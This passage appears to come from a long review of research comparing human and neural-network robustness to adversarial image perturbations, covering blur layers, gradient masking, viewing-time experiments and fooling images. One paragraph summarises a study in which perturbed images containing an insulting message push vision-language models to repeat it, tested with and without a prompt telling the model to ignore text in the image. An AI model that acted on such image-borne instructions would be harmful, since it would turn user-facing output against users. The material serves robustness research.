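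1. For each pixel, the program calculates the angle between that pixel and the centre of the picture, using the viewing distance and the size of the picture on the screen.
2. It looks up the smallest separation the eye can resolve at that angle. This grows in proportion to the angle up to a ceiling, at a rate taken from measurements of the macaque visual system.
3. It converts the separation into pixels, and then into the finest pattern that should remain at that point.
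4. It makes several copies of the whole picture, each blurred by a different amount.
5. It builds the output pixel by pixel, mixing the copies whose blur comes closest to what each position requires.

Finally, the program crops the result to 90% of its width to remove artefacts at the border. Elsayed and colleagues put the layer in front of all ten networks used to compute perturbations, and trained five of them with it in place. Four of those five had counterparts of the same design trained without the layer, and were 3.5 to 5 percentage points less accurate than them on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The blur may not explain all of this drop, because the training with the layer also included pictures with reduced contrast.

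The attacker has to compute the perturbation through the blur layer. If the attacker used the bare network and added the blur afterwards, much of the perturbation budget would go into fine detail near the image's edges that the blur would then erase, making the network look more robust than it is. The gradient is easy to compute through the layer because each blurred pixel is a weighted sum of the original pixels. The layer blurs the gradient too, so neighbouring pixels near the edges get similar gradient values. The attack then changes whole patches together instead of adding speckle, and a person's peripheral vision can pick up these patches.

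Perturbations computed this way influenced people who saw the pictures briefly, but the experiment doesn't show how much the retinal layer contributed, because no participants saw perturbations computed without it. Elsayed and colleagues made only a preliminary test of the layer, using one photograph of a cat that already looked a little like a dog. They computed a perturbation towards "dog" with and without the layer, and judged that the version without it looked less like a dog.

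That is one picture, chosen because the effect was easy to see, and no participants judged it. The perturbations in the main experiment were at least 32 levels in size, so by the estimates above most of their detail would have reached people anyway. The layer probably helps, but the perturbations might have worked without it. A proper test would show people perturbations made with and without the layer, using the same budget and the same networks.

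### Peripheral vision is more than blur

The retinal layer leaves out crowding. Some models of peripheral vision include it by assuming that the brain keeps a summary of the texture in each region, such as the mix of edges and their directions, but not their exact arrangement. In *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, Harrington and Deza (2022) asked whether robust networks discard similar information.

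Harrington and Deza began with random noise and adjusted it until a network's second-to-last layer responded almost as it did to a given photograph. The resulting image shows what the network preserves, since anything the network ignores can differ from the photograph. They made such images with a standard ResNet-50 and with a robust one. For comparison, they made a third set with an established texture model of peripheral vision. The images from the robust network looked like distorted versions of the photographs, while those from the standard network looked nothing like them.

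Twelve students then tried to tell the images apart while looking at the centre of the screen. In one task, they saw three images in turn in peripheral vision, each for 100 milliseconds, and picked the odd one out. In the other, they saw an image at the point of gaze and then chose which of two peripheral images matched it. A chin rest kept them 50 cm from the screen. Each 256-pixel image covered 6.67 degrees, so its finest pattern was about 19 cycles per degree, twice as fine as in the earlier example.

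The students could almost always tell the standard network's images from the original photographs, however far out the images appeared. With the robust network's images, their accuracy fell as the images moved outwards, coming close to chance at slightly over 30 degrees. Accuracy on the texture model's images fell in much the same way. Harrington and Deza conclude that robust networks capture some of what human peripheral vision does. They suggest that people may be robust partly because they learn to recognise objects in peripheral vision as well as when looking straight at them.

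The first conclusion has good support, at least for the two networks tested, but the explanation of human robustness is still a conjecture. The students compared images and didn't name what was in them, and none of the images was a photograph with an adversarial perturbation. Also, a person looking at the middle of a picture 14.2 degrees wide sees all of it within 10 degrees of the point of gaze, far short of the 30 degrees at which the robust network's images became nearly indistinguishable from the photographs. If peripheral vision protects people when they look straight at a picture, it probably does so through earlier learning, which this experiment did not test.

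### Networks with a fovea

If the eye's uneven resolution made people robust, giving networks a similar design should make them more robust too. In 2020 Firestone cited early studies in which a human-like fovea, or a layer imitating the first visual area of the brain, made networks more resistant to distortions and adversarial perturbations.

*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent gain of this kind. Its vision transformer divides a picture into patches and adds two modules to each stage. One describes every patch at three scales, and the other selects which patches the stage will process, roughly as a viewer chooses where to look. With a target of half the patches, the network averaged 33.3% accuracy across a set of attacks, compared with 26.3% for an ordinary transformer of the same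 size. On unperturbed pictures, it scored 81.9% and the ordinary transformer scored 80.9%. The paper's "27%" improvement under attack is relative, and amounts to 7 percentage points.

Akkaya and colleagues' network still scored 32.5% under attack when it processed every patch, so selecting half the patches added less than a point. With a target of a fifth of the patches, accuracy under attack rose to 45.9%, but accuracy on unperturbed pictures fell to 75.4%. They state that the network's blur does not increase with distance from a point of gaze, because every location gets the same three scales. The gain is therefore evidence for combining several scales, not for a biological fovea.

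*FOVI* (2026) imitates the eye more closely. It samples a picture densely in the middle and sparsely further out, following a mathematical model of how the retina maps onto the visual cortex. Networks with a moderate degree of this sampling classified images better than matched networks without it. The paper reports better accuracy and computational efficiency, so it doesn't settle whether a fovea protects against attacks. Akkaya and colleagues also describe a 2025 network that uses human gaze sequences, but its purpose was to avoid relying on misleading shortcuts.

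Shao and colleagues tested more directly whether ignoring fine detail is enough. They started from networks trained to bring their internal responses closer to recordings from the human visual cortex. The more robust of these networks relied more on both coarse patterns and a middle band of 28 to 56 cycles per image, which earlier work had found to be critical for human object recognition. The rank correlation between reliance on the middle band and robustness was 0.98.

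Shao and colleagues then trained new networks to rely on these bands without using brain recordings. They replaced 30% or 50% of the training pictures with versions whose structure was scrambled outside the chosen band. Reliance on the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Reliance on coarse patterns gave only modest gains, even though it changed the networks' preferences much more than training with brain recordings had. So the strong correlation was misleading, and people's insensitivity to fine detail is unlikely to be the main reason for their robustness. However, these were convolutional networks trained on altered pictures, which is not the same as having an eye that never delivers the detail.

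### When a front end only hides the gradient

A front end, or any processing before the main network, can raise accuracy under attack without making the network harder to fool. If the front end makes the gradient useless, the attack fails even though damaging perturbations still exist. Rounding does this because a tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. A yes-or-no choice of patches has the same effect, so an attack on a network like that of Akkaya and colleagues needs a smooth substitute for the choice. Random noise instead obscures the gradient by changing its direction on each run.

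Gap junctions are electrical connections between neighbouring cells, and in the retina they smooth out noise. In *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a grid of light-sensitive cells joined in this way, ran it for 300 milliseconds of simulated time on each picture and passed the result to an ordinary network. With this filter, three networks kept between 44% and 68% accuracy under PGD attacks, compared with about 10% for simpler treatments such as JPEG compression.

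In these tests, the gradient could not pass through the filter. When Yue and colleagues rewrote the filter as a 600-layer network that let the gradient through, the same attacks succeeded, and the perturbations resembled those computed on an unprotected network. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that the filter probably masks the true gradient. They add that the brain sends no feedback to the retina, and suggest that this may protect the visual system. But an attacker who knows how the filter works can calculate the gradient without such feedback. Its absence affects how the brain could learn, but does not determine whether a damaging perturbation exists.

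Warning signs appeared before the final test. When Yue and colleagues also trained the networks on noisy pictures, the filtered ResNet-50 kept 75.7% accuracy under the one-step attack but 83.1% under PGD. With equal budgets, PGD should do at least as much damage as the one-step attack, so the higher accuracy under PGD suggests a faulty gradient. Another attack needed more than ten times as many steps to find the smallest damaging perturbation for the filtered network as for the others, although that perturbation was not the largest among the methods compared.

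Researchers have several other ways to check for a hidden gradient:

- They can raise the budget until the attacker is able to turn every picture plain grey, which takes about 128 levels. Accuracy should then fall to chance, and if it doesn't, the attack is not working.
- They can compute perturbations on the same network without its front end and transfer them. These should not succeed more often than a white-box attack on the full system.
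- They can use an attack that needs no gradient, one that tries out changes and keeps those that lower the probability of the right answer. It shouldn't beat the white-box attack either.

When a network's front end adds random noise, an attacker can run the network many times on the same picture and average the gradients. Dapello and colleagues did this when they measured the accuracy of new networks with internal noise. They also examined an existing design whose front end imitates the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eye, including the variability of its neurons. This front end imposes a limit early in processing, across the whole picture. In another experiment, they trained networks to recognise spoken words with noise, then switched the noise off for the test. Some of the added robustness remained, and that part can't have come from noise hiding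 the gradient during the attack.

With the visual cortex front end, however, accuracy held up only under the weakest attacks. Dapello and colleagues measured it at perturbation budgets of a quarter of a level and one level. On an 8-bit screen, a person would not see the smaller perturbation and would barely see the larger one.

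## Equating processing time

Even when both systems receive the same detail, a person usually has more time to process it. A person can keep looking at a picture, while a standard network gains nothing from a second run on it. Researchers can reduce this difference by limiting the person's time or by giving the machine more computation.

### What a backward mask interrupts

The visual system keeps responding to a briefly shown picture for a while after it disappears. To cut this response short, experimenters immediately show a backward mask, usually a high-contrast random pattern. On the usual account, signals from the mask follow signals from the picture along the same route through the visual areas, with a fixed delay. If the picture was visible for 63 milliseconds, each area has about 63 milliseconds to respond to it before the mask's signals arrive. That is long enough for the first pass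 through the visual areas. But by the time feedback from later areas reaches earlier ones, they are already responding to the mask, so little recurrent processing of the picture can take place.

It is unclear how long a view can last before recurrence matters. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, treat processing during a masked 200-millisecond view as mostly feedforward. But *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) suggests that recurrence may explain why people did better after 150 milliseconds than after 40. If so, a 200-millisecond view includes some recurrent processing. Even at 63 milliseconds, short loops within one visual area may have time to act, so a brief masked view only approximates a single feedforward pass.

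Longer viewing may help people for reasons other than recurrence. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* lists two. People may need time to gather evidence, much as averaging several noisy measurements gives a better estimate, or they may need to move their eyes over the object. Gathering evidence can explain an improvement when viewing time increases from 40 to 150 milliseconds, but eye movements can't, because both times are too short for an eye movement.

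A time limit also makes small effects easier to measure. People with plenty of time name almost every clear photograph of a cat correctly, so a weak influence on their judgement is hard to detect. Elsayed and colleagues chose brief views partly to bring accuracy on clean pictures below 100%.

### The experiment on people with limited time

Elsayed and colleagues tested 38 people with normal or corrected vision. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Participants looked at a cross in the middle of the screen, and then a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions). A mask of ten random black-and-white patterns followed, each lasting 20 milliseconds. Participants pressed one of two buttons to say which class they had seen. They had at least 2.2 seconds after the last pattern to answer, so the mask limited how long they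 could process the picture while still leaving them time to think about their choice.

The perturbations had an L-infinity norm of 32 grey levels, large enough to notice on the screen. Elsayed and colleagues computed them on ten networks through the retinal blurring layer and kept only those that fooled all ten. They also left out pictures that people could sort by colour alone, such as those with large green lawns, which almost always showed dogs.

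Each participant saw pictures in four conditions:

- **Clean:** the photograph without a perturbation.
- **Perturbed:** the photograph with a perturbation towards the other class in the pair, for example a cat perturbed towards "dog".
- **Flipped:** the same perturbation turned upside down before the program added it to the photograph.
- **No correct answer:** a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed towards one of the two classes. These perturbations were slightly larger, at 40 levels, and had to fool only seven of the ten networks.

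Most participants were less accurate on perturbed pictures than on either clean or flipped ones:

| Pair of classes | Participants | Less accurate on perturbed than clean | Less accurate on perturbed than flipped | p-value, perturbed against flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 | Below 0.001 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 | 0.05 |
| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | Below 0.001 |

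The comparison with clean pictures shows only that the perturbation made the task harder, which any visible noise might do. The control for this is to flip the perturbation, which keeps its size and its mix of coarse and fine patterns but stops the patterns from lining up with the object. Flipping also removes nearly all the effect on networks. On two networks outside the group of ten, flipped perturbations produced the intended wrong answer for at most 1.5% of pictures. Since people also did better when the perturbation was flipped, a general loss of image quality can't explain all their extra errors.

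The p-values in the table come from averages over all trials, and counting participants gives weaker evidence. If the flip made no difference, at least 22 of 35 people would do worse on the perturbed pictures about 9% of the time. The corresponding figure is 8% for spiders and snakes and 1% for broccoli and cabbage. The effect is in the same direction for all three pairs, which strengthens the case, though many people took part in more than one.

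The condition with no correct answer tests whether the perturbation steers people towards a particular class. Both buttons are wrong, so making the object harder to see can't lower accuracy. If the perturbation had no influence, people would pick the targeted class half the time. They picked it significantly more often for all three pairs, with the strongest effect for spiders and snakes and the weakest for broccoli and cabbage. This is the best evidence in the experiment that people and networks share some sensitivity, because blurring an aeroplane gives no obvious reason to answer "dog" rather than "cat".

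Response times support this account less clearly. When no correct answer was available, the bias was significant among the fastest third of responses but not among the slowest. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that people answered quickly when the perturbation had given them a clear impression. Slow answers may also include more guesses. When a correct answer was available, people tended to respond more slowly to perturbed pictures than to clean or flipped ones, possibly because features of the true object competed with those of the targeted class. Only two of these comparisons were significant.

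### One data set in two papers

The first experiment in Veerabadran and colleagues' 2023 paper almost certainly describes the same data as the 2018 paper, so the two should count as one experiment rather than an experiment and a successful replication. Both have 38 participants, brief masked views, the same three pairs of classes, perturbations of 32 levels and an upside-down control. Both papers also report 35 participants for cats and dogs, 24 for spiders and snakes, and 32 for broccoli and cabbage, and they share seven authors.

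The later paper's new analysis is still useful. Veerabadran and colleagues found a higher mean error rate for perturbed pictures than for flipped ones, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. The perturbations therefore had a small but measurable effect on people.

They also raise another explanation that the flipped control doesn't rule out. A perturbation of 32 levels may hide the part of the picture that distinguishes a cat from a dog, such as the ears, while the flipped version would cover some other part, leaving the cat easier to recognise. The extra errors would then come from missing information and not from any resemblance to a dog. This explanation is less convincing for the results with no correct answer, since there was no cat or dog to hide.

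### What happens when people have unlimited time

Elsayed and colleagues write that their perturbations fooled people with limited time but not people without a limit. They had little evidence for the claim about people without a limit. They invited readers to look at the printed examples, and they surveyed 13 people about one picture of a spider. In the timed experiment, four of the six people who saw the perturbed version of that picture had called it a snake, compared with one of the four who saw the clean version.

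Veerabadran and colleagues later ran an untimed version of the cat and dog task with 50 people recruited online. The error rate was 13.5% for perturbed pictures and 8.9% for the flipped control. People still classified most of the perturbed pictures correctly, but the perturbation caused 4.6 percentage points more errors than the control, a statistically significant difference.

This is within the range of 4 to 9 points from the timed experiment. The two figures can't be compared closely because they come from different participants and settings, and the timed range covers all three pairs of classes, but they don't show that unlimited time removes the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues take the untimed result as a sign that some of the original effect may come from the perturbation hiding parts of the image, since looking longer can't bring back hidden detail. The same result would appear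 if people remained sensitive to the adversarial pattern however long they looked. The untimed test can't separate these explanations because both predict more errors on perturbed pictures.

### Two explanations of resistance

Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people might resist the perturbations when they have time. Recurrent processing may make people robust, perhaps because feedback corrects a mistaken first impression, in which case networks with recurrent connections might also become robust. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to different perturbations. All ten guide models were feedforward, and a perturbation computed on a feedforward network may not transfer to a system with feedback.

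A new attack could distinguish between the two explanations. If recurrence protects people, perturbations computed on a recurrent guide model should also fail once people have time to look. If perturbations fail because they transfer poorly from the guide model to people, a guide model that works more like the brain should produce perturbations that succeed even then. The 2018 experiment couldn't test this because it had no recurrent guide model.

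*Seeing in the dark with recurrent convolutional neural networks* (2018) nevertheless cites people's vulnerability at viewing times of less than about 75 milliseconds as a sign that recurrent connections have an important function. That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Later work with perturbations from robust networks found little difference between viewing times of 100 and 800 milliseconds. The choice of guide model explains this more easily than a protection that builds up with time does.

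Recurrence is only one difference that could explain why people resist adversarial perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues list three others: people learn from a richer visual world, use vision for many tasks besides naming objects, and perceive scenes in three dimensions. All three could also affect the first pass of visual processing, so a mask wouldn't remove them.

### Does a time limit remove the ability in dispute?

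The main objection to using masks to limit people's processing time is that they may disable what makes people robust. If feedback is part of how people recognise objects, a masked test measures the robustness of only part of the human visual system, which is like testing a network after deleting half its layers.

Whether it is unfair to limit people's viewing time depends on what they would do with more of it. If they would apply the same knowledge more carefully, a short view limits their performance, as limited memory does in a test of a speaker's grammar. If they would use a different kind of processing that the network lacks, a short view hides a difference in competence. A standard network can't benefit from extra time, so having to limit people's time may itself be evidence that the two systems differ.

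The objection rules out using results from masked views to refute the claim that people do better in ordinary viewing, where they usually have time to look. Those results also can't show that people would be fooled by the worst perturbation within the budget if they could look for as long as they liked.

But the objection doesn't refute the claim about shared sensitivity. A mask can make people less accurate, but it contains no information about which class the attacker has chosen. If people's answers shift towards whichever class the attacker targets, whether "dog" or "cat", the perturbation must carry some information that the human visual system uses.

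The time limit is also appropriate for testing whether the human first pass is harder to disrupt than a network's single run. People did better on this comparison than the title of the 2018 paper suggests. Elsayed and colleagues tested the same perturbations on two networks they hadn't used to compute them, and these networks' accuracy was 72 to 89 percentage points lower on perturbed pictures than on flipped ones. For people, who saw the pictures only briefly, the difference was 4 to 9 points. So the extra time people normally have doesn't explain most of the difference between people and these networks.

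The two networks in this comparison were close relatives of the ten that the attacker used, so the perturbations suited them better than they suited a human brain. The networks also chose from many labels, while people pressed one of two buttons. Any difference that remains after equating time could therefore come from the attacker's knowledge or the different answer choices.

### How exposure changes who scores higher

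Experiments on unperturbed photographs show how much a result can depend on viewing time. Kul and Wills used pictures of household objects in unusual positions and settings. In their first experiment, 25 people chose among ten categories after a masked view of each picture. They were right 86% of the time when the view lasted 50 milliseconds and 92% when it lasted 200. Most of the networks tested had a new final layer trained for the same categories.

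At an exposure of 200 milliseconds, people beat all the convolutional networks and one of two vision transformers. They did about as well as the other transformer and CoCa, a model trained on both pictures and text. At 50 milliseconds, people still beat the convolutional networks, but CoCa and both transformers scored higher than people. The statistical evidence for this reversal was weak for CoCa and absent or inconclusive for the transformers. The ranking an experimenter reported could therefore depend on which exposure they tested.

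The effect was larger when people had to name the object in their own words. One group of 25 saw each picture for 50 milliseconds before a mask, and another group of 25 looked for as long as they liked:

| Pictures | People at 50 ms | People without a limit | CoCa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object cut out from its background | 83% | 96% | 75% |
| Full scene | 71% | 94% | 70% |

On full scenes, people led the best model, CoCa, by 1 point after a 50-millisecond glimpse and by 24 points without a time limit. The size of the lead isn't a fair measure of who sees better, because CoCa had to choose among 1,000 labels while people could type any word. But CoCa's score is the same in both comparisons, so the lead grew entirely because people scored higher with more time. Some of their improvement may come from eye movements, which the 50-millisecond group had no time to make.

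The benefit of unlimited time also depended on the background, at 13 points for isolated objects and 23 for full scenes. Kul and Wills report that people who had only a glimpse often mistook helmets for balls, bowls or mugs, which have similar rounded shapes. Time may help most when people have to find the object or when its outline fits several things. Adversarial perturbations make recognition difficult in a different way, so we can't use these figures to predict how much time helps against an attack.

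### Giving a network repeated steps

Researchers can avoid the objection to masking by giving the machine more processing instead of limiting people's processing time. One way is to build recurrence into the network. An early example, *Predify* (2021), added feedback to existing classifiers through predictive coding. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer before it, and the network uses the prediction error to adjust the activity of both layers over several steps.

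A network with feedback must be compared carefully with its feedforward version, because its accuracy on ordinary pictures changes from step to step. The experimenters therefore selected 1,000 ImageNet pictures that each network classified correctly at every step, and gave the attacker the same target throughout. The networks with feedback were more robust than their feedforward counterparts. The experimenters also tested one network with an attack that needs no gradient, because a hidden gradient can be mistaken for robustness. *Perception Over Time* (2022) also reported greater resistance to attacks, using a model that received gradually clearer versions of a picture and combined the information over time.

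More recent evidence is mixed. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) examined networks that estimate motion in video. One of them, RAFT, can refine its estimate any number of times, and extra refinement made it more robust to white-box attacks. A model based on the wiring of the fly's visual system also processes its input continuously over time, but it was the least robust of the three models under every adversarial attack tested. Processing over time did help against ordinary video damage. Recurrence therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, and a benefit against damaged pictures may not carry over to attacks. The study tested motion estimation, so it provides little direct evidence about naming objects.

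Every added step makes the attacker's gradient harder to compute, because the gradient has to pass back through every step. If accuracy under attack rises with the number of steps, the experimenter should check that the attack hasn't simply become weaker.

### Giving a model more computation at test time

Another way to give a machine more time is to let it reason longer before answering. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, using a version of o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, that accepted pictures. The perturbed pictures had an L-infinity budget of 16 levels and came from an attack on Google's Bard, so this was a black-box test. The prompt listed the possible labels. The model's accuracy on these pictures rose as it used more computation.

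McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%, even at the highest level of computation shown. Any wrong label counted as a success for the attacker, including mistakes the model would have made without an attack. Zaremba and colleagues found that more computation also improved accuracy on the clean versions of the pictures, so some of the drop may reflect better recognition in general.

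McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps mainly when the model is already somewhat robust. They tested three related models that answer questions about pictures: one without adversarial training, one with a moderately robust image encoder, and one with extensive adversarial training. They showed each model a picture containing an insulting message and computed a white-box perturbation of up to 16 levels to make the model repeat the message. In some trials, the prompt also told the model to ignore text in the picture.

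The instruction made it much harder for the attacker to raise the probability of the message in the most robust model. It made almost no difference to the moderately robust model, and the model without adversarial training became easier to attack. Each condition had only two runs, but the pattern fits their proposal. In another task, they repeated an instruction in the prompt to add computation, and the attacker needed many more steps to break the robust model.

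An attack made the robust model classify a football as a cube by making the ball look more like a cube. For the model without adversarial training, a noise-like perturbation that left the ball's shape intact was enough. The robust model's mistake is therefore closer to one a person might make, although this is an example and not a test on people.

McDonald and colleagues found the same pattern in a larger reasoning model. Longer reasoning added little robustness until they adversarially trained the model's image encoder, the part that turns a picture into features for the language model. For one picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the model with the robust encoder mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning. With the original encoder, the model mentioned it four times, concluded that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer.

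The example suggests why longer reasoning may be a poor substitute for looking longer. In models of this kind, the encoder typically processes the picture once, and the language model then reasons from the resulting features. If the perturbation has distorted those features, further reasoning still relies on them. A person, by contrast, can look at the snout again, and feedback can change how earlier visual areas respond.

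Other methods apply the extra computation to the picture itself. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) shifts the picture slightly in several directions, realigns the resulting features and combines them. The perturbation affects each shifted copy somewhat differently, so combining the copies partly cancels its effects and preserves the object's features, which agree across copies. The paper reports a substantial gain in robustness even with the smallest shifts. Larger shifts raised the running time of a ResNet-50 from 0.095 to 0.158 seconds.

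*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) describes a method that adjusts a vision-language model's text prompt for each image, using several views of the image and the regions that most influence the model. Averaged over eight image datasets with closely related classes, the method's accuracy was 58.6% without an attack and 40.3% with one. The best adversarially trained model in the comparison also reached 40.3% under attack, but only 42.2% without one. Added computation can therefore sometimes match adversarial training, at least against the attacks in that test. A claim of white-box robustness would require testing against an attacker who takes the prompt adjustment into account.

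None of these experiments gave people the same perturbed pictures, so they can't show whether extra computation brings machines closer to human robustness. A matched test would show people the pictures at several exposure times and run a recurrent network for several numbers of steps. The attacker would compute a new perturbation for each number of steps, with the gradient passing through every step. If people's advantage shrank as the network took more steps, processing time would probably explain part of it.

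## Equating the question and the permitted answers

In the timed experiments, people pressed one of two buttons, while the networks chose from many labels. Such a difference in the answers on offer can change who appears to be fooled, and so can a difference in the question. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat towards "dog". An experimenter could ask people any of these questions about it:

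- **Free naming:** What is this?
- **Forced choice:** Which of these labels fits best?
- **Detection:** Has someone altered this picture?
- **Paired comparison:** Which of these two versions looks more like a dog?

The same person might call the picture a cat, choose "cat" over "dog", notice some speckle, and still pick the perturbed version as the more dog-like of the two. The first two answers suggest that the perturbation failed, but the last suggests that it had some effect.

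### What free naming misses

People often know more than they can put into words, so free naming can miss a weak influence. *Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) showed this with sound. In earlier work, researchers had stripped spoken commands of the features a speech-recognition program didn't need. The program still understood the commands, but no listener could write them down, and the researchers called them unintelligible.

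Lepori and Firestone made similar clips and ran five experiments with 100 people each. In one, people heard each of 54 clips played forwards and backwards, and chose the version that contained speech. In others, they supplied the last word of a familiar phrase or solved a simple sum. People succeeded at all these tasks, although they couldn't easily transcribe the clips. The same problem arises with pictures when an experimenter only asks people to name what they see, although here the clips were audio and the program was not a neural network.

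An image classifier picks the best label from a fixed list, usually of 1,000. Firestone suggested giving people the same labels, but nobody can consider 1,000 of them for every picture. Experimenters instead offer the network's label and a few wrong ones, called foils.

A short list of permitted answers also affects the network's score. Suppose that, after an attack on a picture of a cat, a network assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "teapot", 0.06 to "cat" and 0.01 to "dog". The network is wrong if it can choose from its full list, but right if it can answer only "cat" or "dog", because "cat" is six times as probable as "dog". If people choose between two buttons, a fair test therefore restricts the network to the same two labels, and the attacker has to aim for the wrong one.

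### Asking people to choose a network's label

Fooling images are an extreme case because they have no correct label. Nguyen and colleagues made a well-known set in 2015 with a program that repeatedly altered patterns at random and kept those that a network labelled most confidently. They described some of the images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but hadn't tested this on people.

For *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight experiments with these and other adversarial images. They recruited about 200 people online for each of the first seven experiments and 400 for the last. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers and asked them to guess those answers.

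In the first experiment, people saw 48 fooling images one at a time. Each came with the network's label and one foil drawn at random from the labels of the other 47. People chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But a random foil can be easy to reject. An orange-yellow blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel simply because of its colour. Zhou and Firestone therefore replaced the random foil with the network's own second choice, which for the blob was "pretzel", and agreement fell to 62%.

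The researchers then offered participants all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, and another answered the question "What is this?". Both groups agreed with the machine on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% expected by chance. Trying to think like a machine therefore made little difference.

The remaining experiments used other kinds of image:

- For patterns like television static, people saw a label with five photographs of that object and picked the matching pattern from eight.
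- For altered handwritten digits, they guessed which wrong digit the machine had seen.
- For photographs with a small altered patch in one corner, they chose between the network's label and a random foil.
- For computer-rendered objects with an altered surface, they made the same choice after seeing three views of the object.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many people and how many images scored above chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate mean agreement for every experiment. The table combines both sets of figures.

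| Images | Options | Mean agreement | Chance | People above chance | Images above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling images | Network's label or a random foil | 74% | 50% | 98% | 94% |
| Same images | Network's first or second choice | 62% | 50% | 91% | 71% |
| Same images, guessing the machine's answer | 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 88% | 79% |
| Same images, "What is this?" | 48 labels | 10% | 2% | 90% | 81% |
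| 8 static patterns | 8 patterns for each label | 29% | 12.5% | 81% | 100% |
| 100 altered digits | 9 digits | 16% | 11% | 89% | 73% |
| 22 photographs with an altered patch | Network's label or a random foil | 73% | 50% | 87% | 100% |
| 106 rendered objects | Network's label or a random foil | 60% | 50% | 83% | 78% |

### Why 90% of people can be above chance when agreement is weak

The results of the two 48-label experiments are both correct, though they seem contradictory. About 90% is the share of people who agreed with the network at above-chance rates, while 10% is the share of images on which the average person agreed with it.

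A person who guesses among 48 labels for each of 48 images will match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone therefore counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues point out that this rule would count about 45% of blindfolded participants as above chance.

If every participant had a 10% chance of matching the network on each image, the probability of getting fewer than two matches in 48 attempts would be about 4%. The rule would count about 98% of these people as agreeing with the network, although each would disagree with it on nine images out of ten on average. The share of people above chance therefore measures how widespread a tendency is, while mean agreement measures how strong it is. Here the tendency was common but weak. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network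 on half or more of the images.

*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, an independent blog post, counts only people whose individual scores were reliably above chance. Under this stricter rule, the share of people counted falls from 88% to 47% in the experiment on guessing the machine's answer from 48 labels, and from 81% to 8% for the static patterns.

The second drop overstates the problem. Each person made only eight choices about the static patterns, and the blog's rule required at least five matches, so someone with a real but modest ability would usually have fallen short. The post's finding about the altered digits is more damaging. People answered "8" far more often than any other digit, whatever label the network had given, which looks more like a general habit than insight into the network's mistakes.

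Agreement also varied widely between images. Some images, such as one that a network had labelled "chainlink fence", looked like the object named. But for about three quarters of the images in the 48-label experiments, the label people chose most often was not the network's. On average, the network's label ranked ninth or tenth in people's order of preference, which is still much better than chance. In the experiment where people guessed the machine's answer, the network's label was among their top five for 63% of the images.

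Dujmović and colleagues suggest that people made educated guesses from simple features such as colour and curvature. Someone who narrowed 48 labels down to ten plausible ones and guessed among them would be right 10% of the time, close to the observed figure. With two options, someone who ruled out the random foil half the time and guessed otherwise would score 75%. People could therefore have reached these scores without recognising any particular object, although the calculations don't prove that they worked this way.

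### How foils and images change the result

If people use simple features to rule out foils, they should do worse when the foils share those features. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the fooling images and 200 people. Half the participants chose between the network's label and three random foils. The other half chose between the network's label and three foils that the researchers had picked to fit the image. For example, one image showed a fluorescent orange curve that the network called a volcano, and its picked foils were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Guessing would give 25% accuracy in both groups.

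People agreed with the network on 49.8% of the images when the foils were random, but on only 28.5% when the foils were competing labels, which was still significantly above chance. The network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 999 alternatives available. Evidently, people could use the images to identify a group of plausible labels, while the network could use them to choose a single label.

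The choice of image mattered as much. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each class. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the class, then showed the chosen images to new participants with random alternative labels. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the images that looked most like the class and below chance for those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both sets.

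This result weakens the idea that people and the network have the same concept of at least some classes. If they did, any image that strongly fitted the network's concept of a penguin should also look somewhat like a penguin to people. But the experiment doesn't measure how well people do on a typical fooling image, because other people had selected these images as the best and the worst.

Another experiment compared images made for different networks. People chose from ten labels, so guessing would give 10% agreement with the network. They agreed with a classifier of photographs on 26% of the images made to fool it. For a classifier of handwritten digits, agreement was 13.5% for patterns with regular shapes and 10.4% for noise-like ones. The 13.5% figure was significantly above chance, but Dujmović and colleagues note that people tended to answer "0" or "1" and that agreement varied a lot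 between images.

They found no agreement with images they generated themselves. They started from random pixels and used the gradient to alter them until a network was more than 99% confident of a particular label. People saw three such images and five photographs of an object, and picked the image that contained the object. Overall, people did no better than chance, and no single image scored significantly above chance.

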